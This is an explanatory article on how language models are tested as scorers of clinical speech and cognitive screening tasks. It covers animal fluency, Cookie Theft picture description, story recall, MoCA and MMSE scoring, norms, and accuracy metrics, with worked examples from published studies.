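# Language models as scorers of clinical speech and cognitive screening tests

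## How clinical speech tests are scored and where a language model enters

Clinical speech tests are short spoken tasks that clinicians use to look for signs of dementia and psychiatric illness. A person names animals for a minute, describes a drawing, retells a story or answers interview questions, and an examiner gives the responses a number or a grade. Researchers and companies now also use language models, which are trained on large amounts of text, for this scoring. The model reads a transcript and writes a score, a label or an explanation.

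Most of these tests are used for screening, which picks out people who need a closer look. Diagnosis is a clinician's conclusion about which condition, if any, a person has. A dementia diagnosis draws on brain imaging and blood tests as well as cognitive testing (Peled-Cohen and Reichart, 2025, *A Systematic Review of NLP for Dementia*). *The Influence of Age, Gender and Education on Neuropsychological Test Scores* (Scheffels, Ballasch and colleagues, 2023) describes screening instruments as a first step that does not replace a full assessment.

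### The tasks in one clinic visit

Suppose a 74-year-old woman with ten years of schooling comes to a memory clinic because her daughter has noticed that she repeats herself.

In the category fluency test, the examiner asks the patient to name as many animals as she can in one minute. Clinicians use this to measure semantic memory, a person's general knowledge of words and things. In the letter fluency test, she has one minute to say words beginning with F, then another for words beginning with L. *Instructions For the Neuropsychological Battery (Form C2)* (2025), the US National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center manual that American Alzheimer's research centres follow, describes letter fluency as possibly sensitive to trouble in the dominant frontal lobe. For both verbal fluency tests, the examiner applies rules about repetitions, names and the like, then counts the acceptable words. Some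 examiners also note when each word was said. In *The contribution of verbal delayed recall to phonemic but not semantic fluency*, examiners wrote down the answers in 15-second blocks. A transcript without time marks loses this information.

She then describes the Cookie Theft picture, a drawing from the Boston Diagnostic Aphasia Examination in which a boy on a stool takes cookies from a jar while a sink overflows. The task tests language and storytelling. According to Peled-Cohen and Reichart, clinicians listen for repetition, empty or disorganised speech, and roundabout wording such as "the thing you write with" for a pen. A scorer can count how many content units (individual details of the picture) she mentions. A scorer can also grade the whole description for a quality such as coherence.

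She then does two memory tasks. In the first, the examiner reads her a short story about a boy who kicks a ball over a neighbour's fence, and she retells it immediately and again about 20 minutes later. NACC has examiners score each retelling twice, with up to 44 points for exact words and up to 25 for ideas in any wording. The delayed retelling tests episodic memory, the memory for particular events. In the second task, word-list recall, she hears the same 15 words five times and repeats what she can after each reading. She then hears a different list and tries to recall the original words, both immediately and 20 to 30 minutes later. This tests new learning and how much other material interferes with it.

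Low mood can resemble failing memory, so the visit ends with a psychiatric interview. The interviewer asks about mood, sleep and unusual beliefs, then grades each symptom on a scale from absent to severe, with a written description for each grade. The grade depends on both her answers and her manner, such as speaking slowly, having a flat voice or losing track of what she was saying.

The people who score these assessments have varied training. NACC writes its general guidance for technicians and other non-clinicians, and strongly encourages them to record sessions so that a colleague can rescore the answers. At the Cologne hospital where Scheffels and colleagues work, the examiners were neuropsychologists and supervised master's students. A clinician or a specially trained rater usually scores symptom scales.

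### From recording to referral

Suppose the woman gives 14 answers on the animal test, including one repetition and one "unicorn". NACC does not credit repeated or mythical animals, so her score is 12.

| Step | Result for this patient | Who does it now | Can a language model take it over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | One minute of audio | Examiner | No |
| Transcript | 14 answers, with hesitations and asides | Examiner, by hand | Usually a speech recogniser does this instead |
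| Item scores | 12 answers credited, 2 refused | Examiner | Yes |
| Total | 12 | Examiner | Yes, though a simple program can add |
| Comparison with norms | 13th percentile | Examiner, with a table or spreadsheet | Yes, though a lookup program is enough |
| Cut-off | Below the line, so flagged | Examiner or clinician | Yes, by the same lookup |
| Referral | Full assessment | Clinician | It can draft the explanation |

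A speech recogniser is software, such as Whisper, that turns a recording into a transcript. In most automated systems it comes before the language model, so its mistakes affect the later steps. If it leaves out three animals that a patient named, those steps can all run correctly and still produce the wrong referral.

Norms are the distribution of scores in a comparison population, often divided by age and education. Scheffels and colleagues turn a raw score into a percentile rank with the formula

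PR = (Cf − f/2) / N × 100

where N is the number of people in the comparison group, Cf the number who scored the same or lower, and f the number with exactly that score. Say that 200 people of the woman's age and schooling have taken the animal test, that 30 of them named 12 animals or fewer, and that 8 named exactly 12. Her percentile rank is (30 − 4) / 200 × 100, or 13. On the standard normal curve this is a z-score of about −1.1, which means 1.1 standard deviations below average.

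The cut-off is the score at which a clinic flags a person for further assessment. Scheffels and colleagues set it one standard deviation below average, at about the 16th percentile. About one in six people in the comparison group therefore score below it, although everyone in that group had passed a separate test of cognition. That rate is tolerable in a screening test, because a full assessment follows, but the cut-off would be a poor basis for a diagnosis.

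The make-up of the comparison group matters as much as the formula. The Cologne norms come from 1,603 people who had attended a neurology department with suspected cognitive problems and then tested as normal, so the group is not a sample of the healthy public. The norms are split by age, schooling and sometimes gender, and some subgroups may have as few as ten people. In a group that small, one person more or less can move the percentile by up to ten points.

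### Two short tests: the MMSE and the MoCA

Many clinics begin with a brief test of several abilities. The Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE) takes five to ten minutes and gives up to 30 points for orientation in time and place, memory, calculation, copying and language. Scheffels and colleagues report that the usual cut-offs for dementia lie between 24 and 26.

The Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA), also scored out of 30, is designed to detect milder problems, including mild cognitive impairment, a measurable decline that does not yet prevent independent daily life. Nasreddine (2017), in *Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA) Version 8.1 Administration and Scoring Instructions*, treats a score of 26 or above as normal. Anyone who understands the instructions may give the test, but only a health professional with expertise in cognition may interpret the result.

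Two of its rules matter for automated scoring. Letter fluency earns one point for 11 or more words and none for fewer, so a person who finds ten words scores the same as one who finds two. People with 12 or fewer years of schooling receive one extra point. If the woman in the example earns 25 points, her corrected score is 26, which is normal. NACC, however, asks its centres to enter the uncorrected score, so a research file would hold 25 for the same performance. Anyone who trains a model on such files, or compares them with clinic records, has to know whether each score is corrected. A transcript also omits the clock, the cube and the trail of numbers and letters, because they are drawings.

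### Three jobs for a language model

In rule-based scoring, an explicit counting or matching rule determines the score. Examples include counting the animals a person names and matching exact words from a story. Scorers who disagree can go back to the rule. Simple software can already match exact words. A language model is more useful when the rule concerns meaning, as in the 25-point score for ideas, because people phrase the same idea in many ways. Even these rules can be strict. For example, NACC accepts "teenager" for the child in the story but not "guy".

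A judged rating grades a quality such as coherence or symptom severity, which the scoring rule leaves partly to judgement. Two experienced clinicians can give different grades without either making a mistake. Researchers therefore compare the model with one rater or a panel, and the model can agree with raters only about as well as raters agree with each other.

Diagnostic prediction means guessing directly from speech whether a person has a condition, without item scores, norms or, usually, the familiar cut-off. Peled-Cohen and Reichart found that 56% of the 242 papers in their review were about detecting dementia. They describe several ways of using a large language model for diagnostic prediction. Researchers can prompt the model with a transcript and ask for a verdict. They can train a separate classifier on the model's embedding, the list of numbers into which it converts the text. They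 can also use the model to design or extract features of the speech for a classifier to use. A clinician can check a score of 12 animals against the recording in a minute or two, but cannot check a verdict of "probable Alzheimer's disease" in the same way.

The thing under test in all three jobs is a rater configuration, meaning the model together with its prompt, answer format, input and method of computing the score. Changing any of these may change the result.

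### How researchers measure success

Researchers judge a new method against a reference standard, either a diagnosis or an expert's score. For yes-or-no decisions, they mostly report three figures.

- Sensitivity is the share of affected people whom the test flags. If 50 people have dementia and the test flags 40 of them, sensitivity is 80%. Computer scientists call the same figure recall.
- Specificity is the share of unaffected people whom the test leaves unflagged. If 950 people do not have dementia and the test clears 855 of them, specificity is 90%.
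- AUC, short for area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen affected person ranks above a randomly chosen unaffected one. If two affected people get risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two unaffected people get 0.6 and 0.1, the affected person ranks higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5.

A flag is not a diagnosis, because many of the people a test flags may not have the condition. Among the 1,000 people in the sensitivity and specificity examples, the test flags 40 with dementia and 95 without it, so only about 30% of those flagged have dementia. If half the people tested had dementia, the same test would give a figure of about 89%.

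For scores on a scale, researchers ask how close the model comes to the expert.

- Mean absolute error is the average size of the mistakes, whatever their direction. If the expert gives 14, 18 and 19 and the model gives 12, 18 and 20, the errors are 2, 0 and 1, and the mean absolute error is 1 point.
- Correlation tells whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a range from −1 to 1. If the expert gives 10, 15 and 20 and the model gives 15, 20 and 25, the correlation is a perfect 1, although every score is 5 points too high.
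- Intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people, as opposed to differences between raters and random error. For those same three pairs it is 0.67 in the version that demands absolute agreement.

Another version of the intraclass correlation measures only consistency, and it equals 1 for the same data. If a paper reports the figure without naming the version, readers can't rule out that its model is 5 points off on every patient. With a fixed cut-off, an error of that size would misclassify many people.

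### The Pitt corpus and its two offshoots

Much of the research on dementia and speech uses the Pitt corpus, which belongs to DementiaBank, the dementia section of the speech archive TalkBank. According to *Beyond surface form* (2025), the University of Pittsburgh collected it between 1983 and 1988. TalkBank lists 104 controls, 208 people with dementia and 85 with an unknown diagnosis, whom the researchers recorded at yearly visits. Counts differ between papers, and Peled-Cohen and Reichart give 98 controls and 196 people with dementia.

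Both groups described the Cookie Theft picture, but only the dementia group has recordings of word fluency, story recall and sentence construction. Researchers therefore cannot use the corpus to compare people with and without dementia on those tasks, which probably helps explain why picture description dominates the field. The groups also differ in age and gender, and the sound quality varies, which matters a good deal for diagnostic prediction.

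The organisers of a 2020 research competition built ADReSS, a subset of Pitt, to remove some of these problems. Luz, Haider and colleagues (2020), in *Alzheimer's Dementia Recognition through Spontaneous Speech*, selected 78 people with Alzheimer's disease and 78 without, matched for age and gender. They also reduced the noise in the recordings and evened out the volume. The set contains Cookie Theft recordings with detailed human transcripts, from 108 people for training and 48 for testing. Entrants had to classify each person as affected or not and predict their MMSE score.

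In the ADReSS training set, the average MMSE score was 17.0 for people with Alzheimer's disease and 29.1 for the others, whereas a screening clinic sees many people who score in between. Even with this gap, the score does not always match the diagnosis, since one man in the Alzheimer's group scored the full 30 points.

ADReSSo followed in 2021, again with material from Pitt, so a method that does well on all three sets has not passed three independent tests. The added "o" stands for "speech only". Entrants received audio and had to work from the sound itself or transcribe it with a speech recogniser, which is closer to what a clinic would face. Luz, Haider and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting cognitive decline using speech only*, first reported 242 recordings for the diagnosis task and later corrected the number to 237. *Impact of automatic speech recognition quality on Alzheimer's disease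 detection* (2026) divides these into 166 for training, from 87 people with Alzheimer's disease and 79 controls, and 71 for testing, from 35 people with the disease and 36 controls.

ADReSSo adds a third task to the two from ADReSS, in which entrants had to predict which patients would decline. Its 105 recordings are of patients taking a category fluency test at their first visit. TalkBank's *DementiaBank ADReSSo 2021 Challenge* defines decline as a loss of at least 5 MMSE points by the second-year visit.

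## Scoring word lists, recall and picture details by an explicit rule

Suppose a man taking the animal test says "dog, cat, cow, horse, pig, cow, lion, tiger, bird, robin, unicorn". He has said 11 words, but he repeated "cow", "bird" overlaps with "robin", and unicorns do not exist. The table shows how his score falls under stricter rules, and whether he passes if the pass mark is 11, a figure chosen for illustration.

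| Rule | Words refused | Score | Pass mark of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every word | None | 11 | Pass |
| Refuse repetitions | Second "cow" | 10 | Fail |
| Also refuse a general term when a specific one is present | Second "cow", "bird" | 9 | Fail |
| Also refuse mythical animals | Second "cow", "bird", "unicorn" | 8 | Fail |

If the scoring rule excludes only repetitions, the correct score is 10 and the clinic flags the man for further assessment. A scorer who overlooks the second "cow" gives him 11, and the clinic doesn't flag him. The same mistake wouldn't affect whether the clinic flags someone who named 20 animals.

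### Strict and lenient rules

Published rules differ on whether "bird" and "unicorn" count. *Investigating the cognitive architecture of verbal fluency* (Dorchies, Muchembled and colleagues, 2024), a study of 487 healthy French speakers, did not count "bird" when the person also named particular birds. *Animal fluency in people with Parkinson's disease*, a Dutch study, counted "bird" but not "unicorn". The NEPSY-II, a set of tests for children, gives a point for "unicorn", according to *A semantic strength and neural correlates in developmental dyslexia*. The man in the example would score 9 under the Dutch rules. He would also score 9 under a rule that counted "unicorn" but not "bird", though for a different set of words.

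The Canadian Longitudinal Study on Aging, which follows about 50,000 people, scores each animal list in two ways. *Age and sex differences in cognitive performance* (Marinou and Taler, 2026) describes a strict version that gives points only for taxonomically distinct species, and a lenient version that gives a point for each different animal. The man would probably get one point for "bird" and "robin" together under strict scoring and two under lenient scoring. A clinic therefore has to compare a score with norms from the same version.

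In the Canadian study's letter fluency task, proper nouns don't count, and neither does a second word with the same root, such as "eating" after "eat". A speech recogniser's spelling can also affect the score. The French words "porc" (pig) and "port" (harbour) sound the same, so if the recogniser writes "porc" both times, a correct second answer looks like a repetition.

When a language model does the scoring, the prompt has to include all these rules. With only an instruction to count valid animals, the model may score birds and unicorns differently from the people who compiled the norms.

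### Clusters and switches

The total ignores the order of the words. To study how people search their memory, many researchers also use a method that the psychologist Angela Troyer and her colleagues devised. A cluster is a run of neighbouring words from one subcategory, such as farm animals, and a switch is a move from one cluster to the next. The man's list divides like this:

dog, cat | cow, horse, pig, cow | lion, tiger | bird, robin | unicorn

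His list has five clusters and four switches. The scoring includes the second "cow" and the unicorn, because even a mistake gives some information about the search.

Researchers measure cluster size in different ways. Bertola, Cunha Lima and colleagues (2014), in *Impaired generation of new subcategories and switching*, subtract one from the number of words in a cluster, so the man's clusters have sizes of 1, 3, 1, 1 and 0, which average 1.2. *Animal fluency in people with Parkinson's disease* counts every word, so a cluster of three words has a size of three, and the man's average is 2.2.

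Bertola and colleagues also count new subcategories. The man has four (pets, farm animals, wild cats and birds), if the scorer doesn't give the unicorn its own group. If he had then said "sheep", he would have gained a cluster and a switch but no new subcategory, since he had already named farm animals. Among 100 older Brazilians, most with about four years of schooling, the median number of new subcategories was 6 for healthy people, 4 for those with mild cognitive impairment and 3 for those with mild Alzheimer's disease. Average cluster size hardly differed between the groups. But scores overlapped considerably, so the count could not reliably show which group a person belonged to.

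Automatic scorers have difficulty deciding where one cluster ends. Many people would group a dog with pets, but dogs also live on farms. *Automatic Scoring of Semantic Fluency* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2019) compared three rules that use word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. The first rule starts a new cluster when the similarity between two neighbouring words falls below a set threshold. The second detects a sudden change in similarity, and the third tests whether the words in the current cluster are more alike than words picked at random. For one list of 17 animals, the three rules gave 9, 7 and 2 switches. Clusters also depend on culture. Korean speakers often name the animals of the Chinese zodiac in a row, so "rat, ox, tiger, rabbit" can be a single cluster for them.

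Those methods predate today's language models. The closest test of a newer model comes from research on creativity, in which people think of new uses for everyday objects. In *AI-based Scoring of Memory Search Processes in a Creative Thinking Task*, GPT-5 correctly labelled 80% of the clustering responses and 76% of the switching responses without seeing any examples. If the same rates held for the man's list, GPT-5 would miss about one of his four switches and count about one where he had stayed in the same cluster, so the total might still be four despite the two errors.

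Even a correct switch count may be of little use to a clinician. *Adaptive pathways for multimodal community-based detection of cognitive impairment* reports an automated analysis of 66 people's speech on the animal test, including its clusters and switches. The resulting measures correlated only weakly (about 0.1 to 0.3) with cognitive outcomes and blood markers.

### Asking a model to label each word

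Researchers can ask a model to judge every word instead of asking it for a total. Marinković and Žabkar (2025) did this with a Slovenian test in which people say words beginning with L. They described the task in the prompt and asked the model to label each word as correct, a repetition, an intrusion (a word that breaks the rule) or a neologism (an invented word), and to explain each decision. They set out to compare DeepSeek V3, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Claude 3.5 and Mistral, but their abstract gives no accuracy figures. With word-by-word labels, an examiner who doubts a total can look for the label that caused it.

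Rajher and Žabkar (2025), in *Automated Explainable Schizophrenia Assessment from Verbal-Fluency Audio*, gave GPT-4o a larger role. They used a Slovenian speech recogniser to transcribe Marinković's recordings of 58 people with schizophrenia and 68 healthy people doing animal and letter-L fluency tests. GPT-4o first removed irrelevant words from the transcript. In a second pass, it replaced words that the recogniser seemed to have transcribed wrongly, such as "lon" for "slon" (elephant). The instructions allowed a change only when the intended word was obvious. GPT-4o then tagged intrusions and neologisms.

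The correction step is risky because GPT-4o received only text. It could not distinguish a recogniser that mistranscribed "slon" from a patient who said "lon". In the second case, the correction would credit the patient with a word they never said and hide a possible symptom. The corrections also seem to have affected the two groups differently. The most influential feature in the final classifier was the similarity between the transcripts before and after correction.

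Rajher and Žabkar report how well the whole system separated patients from healthy people, but not how many words GPT-4o labelled correctly. *Automated speech-fluency explanations for schizophrenia diagnosis* (Rajher, Marinković and colleagues, 2025) is a journal version of the same study, also with 126 participants.

No published trial appears to compare the word counts of a model released in 2026 with an examiner's counts on a clinical fluency test. Some recent work skips the count. In *Explainable and Generalisable LLM-based Cognitive Decline Detection with Spontaneous Speech* (2026), a language model reads an animal-test transcript and predicts a diagnosis, citing signs such as repeated animals and trouble finding words.

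### Leaving the counting to ordinary code

*Agentic Cognitive Profiling* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, is the most detailed test of rule-based scoring. Its system uses a language model to interpret the answers and ordinary code to do the arithmetic. It scores six spoken tasks from the MoCA and two delayed recalls of a 16-word list, in four steps.

1. An assigner sends each answer to an examiner agent, which is the language model with a prompt for that particular task. The prompt contains the scoring rules, the answer format and some worked examples.
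2. The examiner agent picks out the relevant parts of the transcript. For the animal test, it lists the animals, removes repetitions and interprets colloquial Cantonese names.
3. The agent passes its list to a short piece of code, which returns the number of items. Other functions check for particular words or work out the recall scores.
4. A verifier agent compares the result with the transcript. If it finds a mistake, it sends back a comment and the examiner agent tries again. The loop runs at most three times, after which the system accepts the result even if the verifier still objects.

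The language model was Qwen3-8B, a small 2025 model that the researchers ran on their own computers. Their data came from 402 Cantonese speakers aged 60 or over, 68 of whom made up the test set. People had transcribed the recordings by hand and marked where each task began and ended, so speech recognition errors did not affect the results.

The researchers then removed the verifier and the code in turn. The table gives the percentage of people whose score exactly matched the human assessor's.

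| Task and maximum score | Full system | Without verifier | Without code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal fluency (1) | 98.5 | 97.1 | 98.5 |
| Repeating digits (2) | 98.5 | 98.5 | 77.3 |
| Subtracting sevens from 100 (3) | 82.4 | 70.6 | 63.2 |
| Saying what two things have in common (2) | 82.3 | 64.7 | 67.6 |
| All six MoCA tasks, weighted by points | 90.5 | 85.5 | 79.2 |
| Word list after 10 minutes (16) | 94.1 | 94.1 | 27.9 |
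| Word list after 30 minutes (16) | 92.6 | 92.6 | 23.5 |

Kang and colleagues' main scoring result, 90.5%, covers only the MoCA tasks. The code's benefit is clearest in word recall. With the code, the 10-minute score was exactly right for about 64 of the 68 people. That number fell to about 19 without it, and the average error was more than two words.

Those errors affected the screening results too. The researchers flagged people whose MoCA or recall scores fell below fixed cut-offs, without training a classifier. With the full system, this screening matched the clinical assessors' judgement for 82.4% of people, compared with 69.1% without the code.

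A larger or newer model might well count better than Qwen3-8B, but nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with one. Code would still be safer for the final count, because it always returns the same number for the same list. Some tasks may not need a language model at all. A simple program can find 16 known words in a typed transcript, but Kang and colleagues compare their scoring only with reduced versions of their own system, not with such a program.

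### How a one-point item hides counting errors

Animal fluency seems to be an exception in the table, since the match stays at 98.5% even without the code. The MoCA gives its single fluency point for reaching 11 words, so a counting error changes the score only when it moves the count across that threshold. If a person names 16 animals and the system counts 13, the correct score and the system's score are both 1.

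Kang and colleagues also report the error in the count itself, which averaged 0.54 animals per person for the full system. In one of their examples, the examiner agent wrote out 12 animals that the speaker had named but passed a list of 13 to the code, having added a bear. The verifier approved the result with a note that all 12 animals were in the transcript. The speaker gets one point for either count, but a clinic that converts the count into a percentile would look up the wrong number.

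The verifier was also poor at detecting missing answers. In one subtraction test, the examiner agent listed 76, 69 and 62, which the speaker had not said. The verifier rejected these numbers, and the agent replaced them with 79, 72 and 65, which the speaker had not said either. After a second rejection, the agent kept only 93 and 84. The verifier accepted this list, although the speaker had also said 81, 64 and 57. In a fluency test, such omissions would lower a person's score.

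Some disagreements came from the rule itself. One person said that a train and a bicycle both "use wheels to move". The examiner agent gave the point, as the human assessor had, but the verifier took it away.

### Twenty-two questions about one picture

A scorer can also reduce picture description to counting by using a fixed set of questions. Kleiman (2026), in *Evaluating large language model performance and reliability in scoring picture description tasks*, divided the Cookie Theft picture into 22 content units and wrote a true-or-false question for each. The questions cover, for example, whether the speaker mentioned a boy and whether the speaker described the sink overflowing.

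The test used 25 descriptions from the ADReSSo recordings, 13 from people with normal cognition and 12 from people with impairment. A speech recogniser transcribed them, and Kleiman corrected the transcripts by hand. Three people answered the 22 questions for each transcript: Kleiman, a neuropsychologist and a layperson trained in the task. They then discussed every disagreement with a second neuropsychologist until all four agreed, and the agreed answers served as the reference standard. The human work took about 50 hours, which explains the small sample.

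Kleiman tested five models from 2024: GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo from OpenAI, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus from Anthropic, and Llama 3 70B from Meta. Kleiman excluded other models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, because they could not reliably produce the required answer format. Each of the five was tested with four prompting strategies, all of which required a brief explanation before the answer.

| Strategy | What the model received | Average errors per transcript, out of 22 |
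|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | All the questions, with no examples | 1.58 |
| Few-shot | All the questions, with two worked examples | 1.25 |
| Prompt chaining | One question at a time, with examples | 1.72 |
| Self-consistency | The few-shot prompt three times, keeping the median answer | 1.19 |

The human raters averaged 1.20 errors, or about 5% of their answers. The examples brought the models close to that figure, probably because they covered questions that people often misunderstand. Asking one question at a time led to more errors, especially for Claude 3 Sonnet, which averaged 2.48 per transcript. Running the few-shot prompt three times was not significantly better than running it once.

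Many of the errors involved two content units that are easy to confuse: the stool tipping over and the boy falling off it. One participant said "I thought the kid's going to fall off the stool", which describes only the boy, but most models and some human raters also gave credit for the stool. Another participant said that the boy was on the stool and the stool was about to fall, and GPT-4o and one human rater wrongly credited the boy's fall as well. Similarly, when someone mentioned water spilling on the floor, every model gave credit for an overflowing sink in at least one run.

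These mistakes are understandable, since a boy standing on a stool that tips over will usually fall too. But the scoring rule gives credit only for what the speaker said, so a reader who fills in the rest of the scene will score too generously. The total score can also hide such errors, because one wrongly credited detail and one wrongly refused detail cancel out.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equally good"

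Kleiman found no significant difference in accuracy between the human raters and any of the five models, and described their performance as comparable. A non-significant result means the data are compatible with no difference, but they may be equally compatible with a difference large enough to matter.

Suppose a model and a human make the same average number of errors on 25 transcripts, and the gap between them varies between transcripts with a standard deviation of 1.3 errors. The 95% confidence interval for the average gap then runs from about half an error in the human's favour to half an error in the model's. Since the human raters made only 1.2 errors per transcript, the model could be making over 40% more errors in the long run, and the test would probably not detect it. Kleiman calculated that the comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference of 0.6 standard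 deviations, so its chance of detecting a smaller one was lower.

To show that two scorers are equally good, researchers must decide in advance how large a difference they would tolerate, such as a quarter of a content unit per transcript. They then need enough transcripts for the whole confidence interval of the difference to fall within that limit. With the spread in the example, this would take more than 100 transcripts.

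The same caution applies to single questions. Kleiman compared each of the five models with the human raters on each of the 22 questions. Three of these 110 comparisons were significant before correction for multiple testing, fewer than the five or six expected by chance.

The three human raters also had an advantage because they helped decide the consensus used as the standard, and the models did not. The true gap could therefore be more favourable to the models than the reported figures. Kleiman separately measured how closely repeated runs of a model agreed, but agreement does not show that the scores were accurate, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

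Kleiman plans to test reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, on a larger set of recordings. No repeat of the experiment with newer models appears to be available yet. At 2024 prices, scoring one description cost about 1 cent with GPT-4o and 8 cents with Claude 3 Opus, so the price of the models is unlikely to be the obstacle to repeating it. The main expense is having experts score the same descriptions for comparison.

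### Retelling a story

Story recall is harder to score by rule than a word list. *Automated Scoring of Narrative Recall Assessments Using Large Language Models* (Kleiman, Rader and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on the Craft Story, a tale about a boy and his ball, which American Alzheimer's centres use. The study had 28 participants, half with mild cognitive impairment, and used hand-corrected transcripts. GPT-4o received examples and the human raters' criteria, and had to explain its answers.

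GPT-4o's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.654 for immediate recall and 0.655 for delayed recall. The two sets of scores shared about 43% of their variation (the square of the correlation), so they could still differ considerably for individual patients. A correlation also cannot show whether GPT-4o consistently scored too high or too low. Some of the disagreement may come from the human scores, since the raters agreed only moderately with each other.

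The researchers also checked how well each set of scores separated people with mild cognitive impairment from the others. For immediate recall, GPT-4o's scores did better, with an AUC of 0.765 against 0.638 for the human scores. For delayed recall, the human scores did better, at 0.747 against 0.662. With 14 people in each group, both differences could easily be due to chance. Even if GPT-4o's advantage on immediate recall were real, it would not prove that GPT-4o had followed the scoring rule more accurately, because a scorer can depart from the rule in a way that happens to separate the groups.

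Automatic scoring lets researchers rescore old transcripts under a new rule. Kleiman and colleagues wrote a second set of questions that distinguished general answers from specific ones and weighted them differently. This raised the AUC for immediate recall to 0.798 but did not help with delayed recall. They also found that GPT-4o sometimes made things up and that its scores varied from run to run, and concluded that the method was not ready for clinical use. They expected newer reasoning models to do better, but no retest on the Craft Story seems to have been published.

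### When the score depends on timing

In all three studies with Qwen3-8B and the 2024 models, people typed or corrected the transcripts. A clinic that wanted to save time would probably use a speech recogniser instead. According to *Artificial intelligence-based speech error detection to differentiate primary progressive aphasia variants*, recognisers such as Whisper often leave out repetitions and other speech errors. If the recogniser dropped the second "cow" from the man's list, his total would still be correct under a rule that doesn't count repetitions. But the clinician wouldn't see the repetition, which can be a sign of poor working memory.

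Timing is a harder problem. Motor neuron disease, for example, weakens the muscles used in speech, so a patient may say few words in a minute only because each one takes a long time to pronounce. The Edinburgh Cognitive and Behavioural ALS Screen corrects for this by estimating the thinking time per word. After the fluency test, the patient reads the correct words aloud while the clinician times the reading. The clinician subtracts this time from 60 seconds and divides the result by the number of words. A patient who finds 12 words and reads them in 12 seconds has an index of 4 seconds per word. A patient who finds 12 words but takes 24 seconds to read them has an index of 3, which is better.

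Mirheidari, Ing and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic estimation of verbal fluency index in people with Motor Neuron Disease*, tried to estimate the index without the reading step. They recorded 42 patients saying words that began with P and S, and transcribed the recordings with WhisperX, a version of Whisper that also gives the time of each word. These times were not accurate enough, because speech recognisers are trained mostly on continuous speech and often misplace or miss the pauses between isolated words. The researchers therefore corrected the times with a second program that detects when someone is speaking. Ordinary language software then removed names, repetitions and hesitations, and a statistical model estimated the index, so the scoring did not involve a language model.

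The estimates were good overall, accounting for about 86% of the variation in the index for P-words and 83% for S-words. They were less accurate for the 20 patients with dysarthria (slurred or weak speech), even though the index is meant to make the test fair to people with impaired speech. The word error rate is the number of words that the recogniser substitutes, drops or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. With filler sounds removed, this rate for P-words was 22% for patients with dysarthria and 8% for the others. In one case WhisperX wrote "pod" when the patient had said "part". For S-words, the error in the estimated index was about twice as large for patients with dysarthria (0.117 against 0.060 on a normalised scale).

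## Rating coherence, severity and psychiatric symptoms

Many of the qualities that clinicians listen for in speech have no rule for counting them. An invented description of the Cookie Theft picture illustrates this: "Well, she's doing that, and he's up there getting them for her. It's all coming down now. She hasn't noticed. They'll be in trouble."

Suppose two speech-language pathologists grade how clearly the speaker uses pronouns, from 0 (normal) to 3 (severe). One has the picture on the desk and easily matches "he" to the boy, "them" to the cookies and "it" to the water, so gives a 1. The other imagines a listener who has never seen the picture and couldn't tell that "she" is the mother, that "her" is the girl, or what is coming down, and gives a 3. Both raters are competent, but the grade's definition doesn't specify which listener to imagine.

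The clinic could add a rule about the listener, but its raters would still have to decide where a mild problem becomes moderate. A language model also has to separate mild from moderate, and its threshold may differ from the raters'.

The most direct way to test a model's grades is to compare them with those of several experts who have seen the same material. That takes a lot of expert time, so many researchers instead check whether the grades differ between patients and healthy people. But grades can differ between these groups without measuring what they are meant to measure. For example, if a model gave every short description a bad grade for pronouns, the grades would separate the groups whenever patients spoke less.

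### Seven grades for one picture

The most detailed dementia study of this kind relies mainly on the group comparison. *AI-based Cognitive-linguistic Features for Dementia Assessment in Picture Description* (Xu, Kadambi and colleagues, 2026) takes seven qualities from an earlier clinical analysis of the Cookie Theft picture and uses a four-part prompt to have language models grade each from 0 (normal) to 3 (severe).

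1. It gives the model its role and purpose, describes the picture and explains the marks that show pauses in the transcript.
2. It defines the seven qualities.
3. It sets out a template. For every grade, the model must give a reason and quote the speaker's own words, and it must also summarise the problems it found.
4. It provides five graded examples, which a senior speech-language pathologist had checked.

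The researchers tested four models from 2024 on 459 descriptions from the Pitt corpus, 277 from patients and 182 from controls. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and the small open model Llama 3.2 3B. The table gives the results for Claude, which did best. The gap is the difference between the patients' and controls' average grades, measured in standard deviations and corrected for age, gender and education.

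| Quality | Controls, average grade | Patients, average grade | Gap, human transcripts | Gap, automatic transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioning the most important things | 0.60 | 1.57 | 1.15 | 0.83 |
| Using specific words ("boy", not "child") | 0.65 | 1.51 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Clear pronouns | 0.37 | 1.27 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Causes and order of events | 1.06 | 1.75 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Characters' thoughts and feelings | 1.48 | 2.05 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
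| Grammar, sounds and word meaning | 1.11 | 1.96 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| General thinking and perception | 0.94 | 1.96 | 1.04 | 0.85 |

If the grades were normally distributed, a randomly chosen patient would have a worse grade than a randomly chosen control about 79% of the time with a gap of 1.15, and about 65% of the time with a gap of 0.53.

The averages also show that a grade can separate the groups and still describe a person poorly. On characters' thoughts and feelings, healthy people averaged 1.48, about halfway between mild and moderate impairment. Speech-language pathologists who reviewed Claude's output said this was probably because the usual instruction is to tell the examiner everything in the picture, which doesn't include guessing what the characters are thinking.

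People with worse grades tended to have lower MMSE scores, with correlations from −0.39 to −0.65. Part of this correlation probably comes from the difference between the groups, since the patients averaged 19.7 on the MMSE and the controls 29.1. Any measure that separates these groups will correlate with the MMSE when researchers pool them, even if it can't rank the patients among themselves.

Xu and colleagues also compared grades across two visits for people who described the picture at both and whose diagnosis was the same each time. The intraclass correlation between the visits was 0.41 to 0.55 for Claude, so only about half the variation in grades came from lasting differences between people. Visits in the Pitt study were about a year apart, and some patients had probably declined in between, which would lower the correlation. Even so, a one-grade change between visits would be weak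 evidence that a patient was getting worse.

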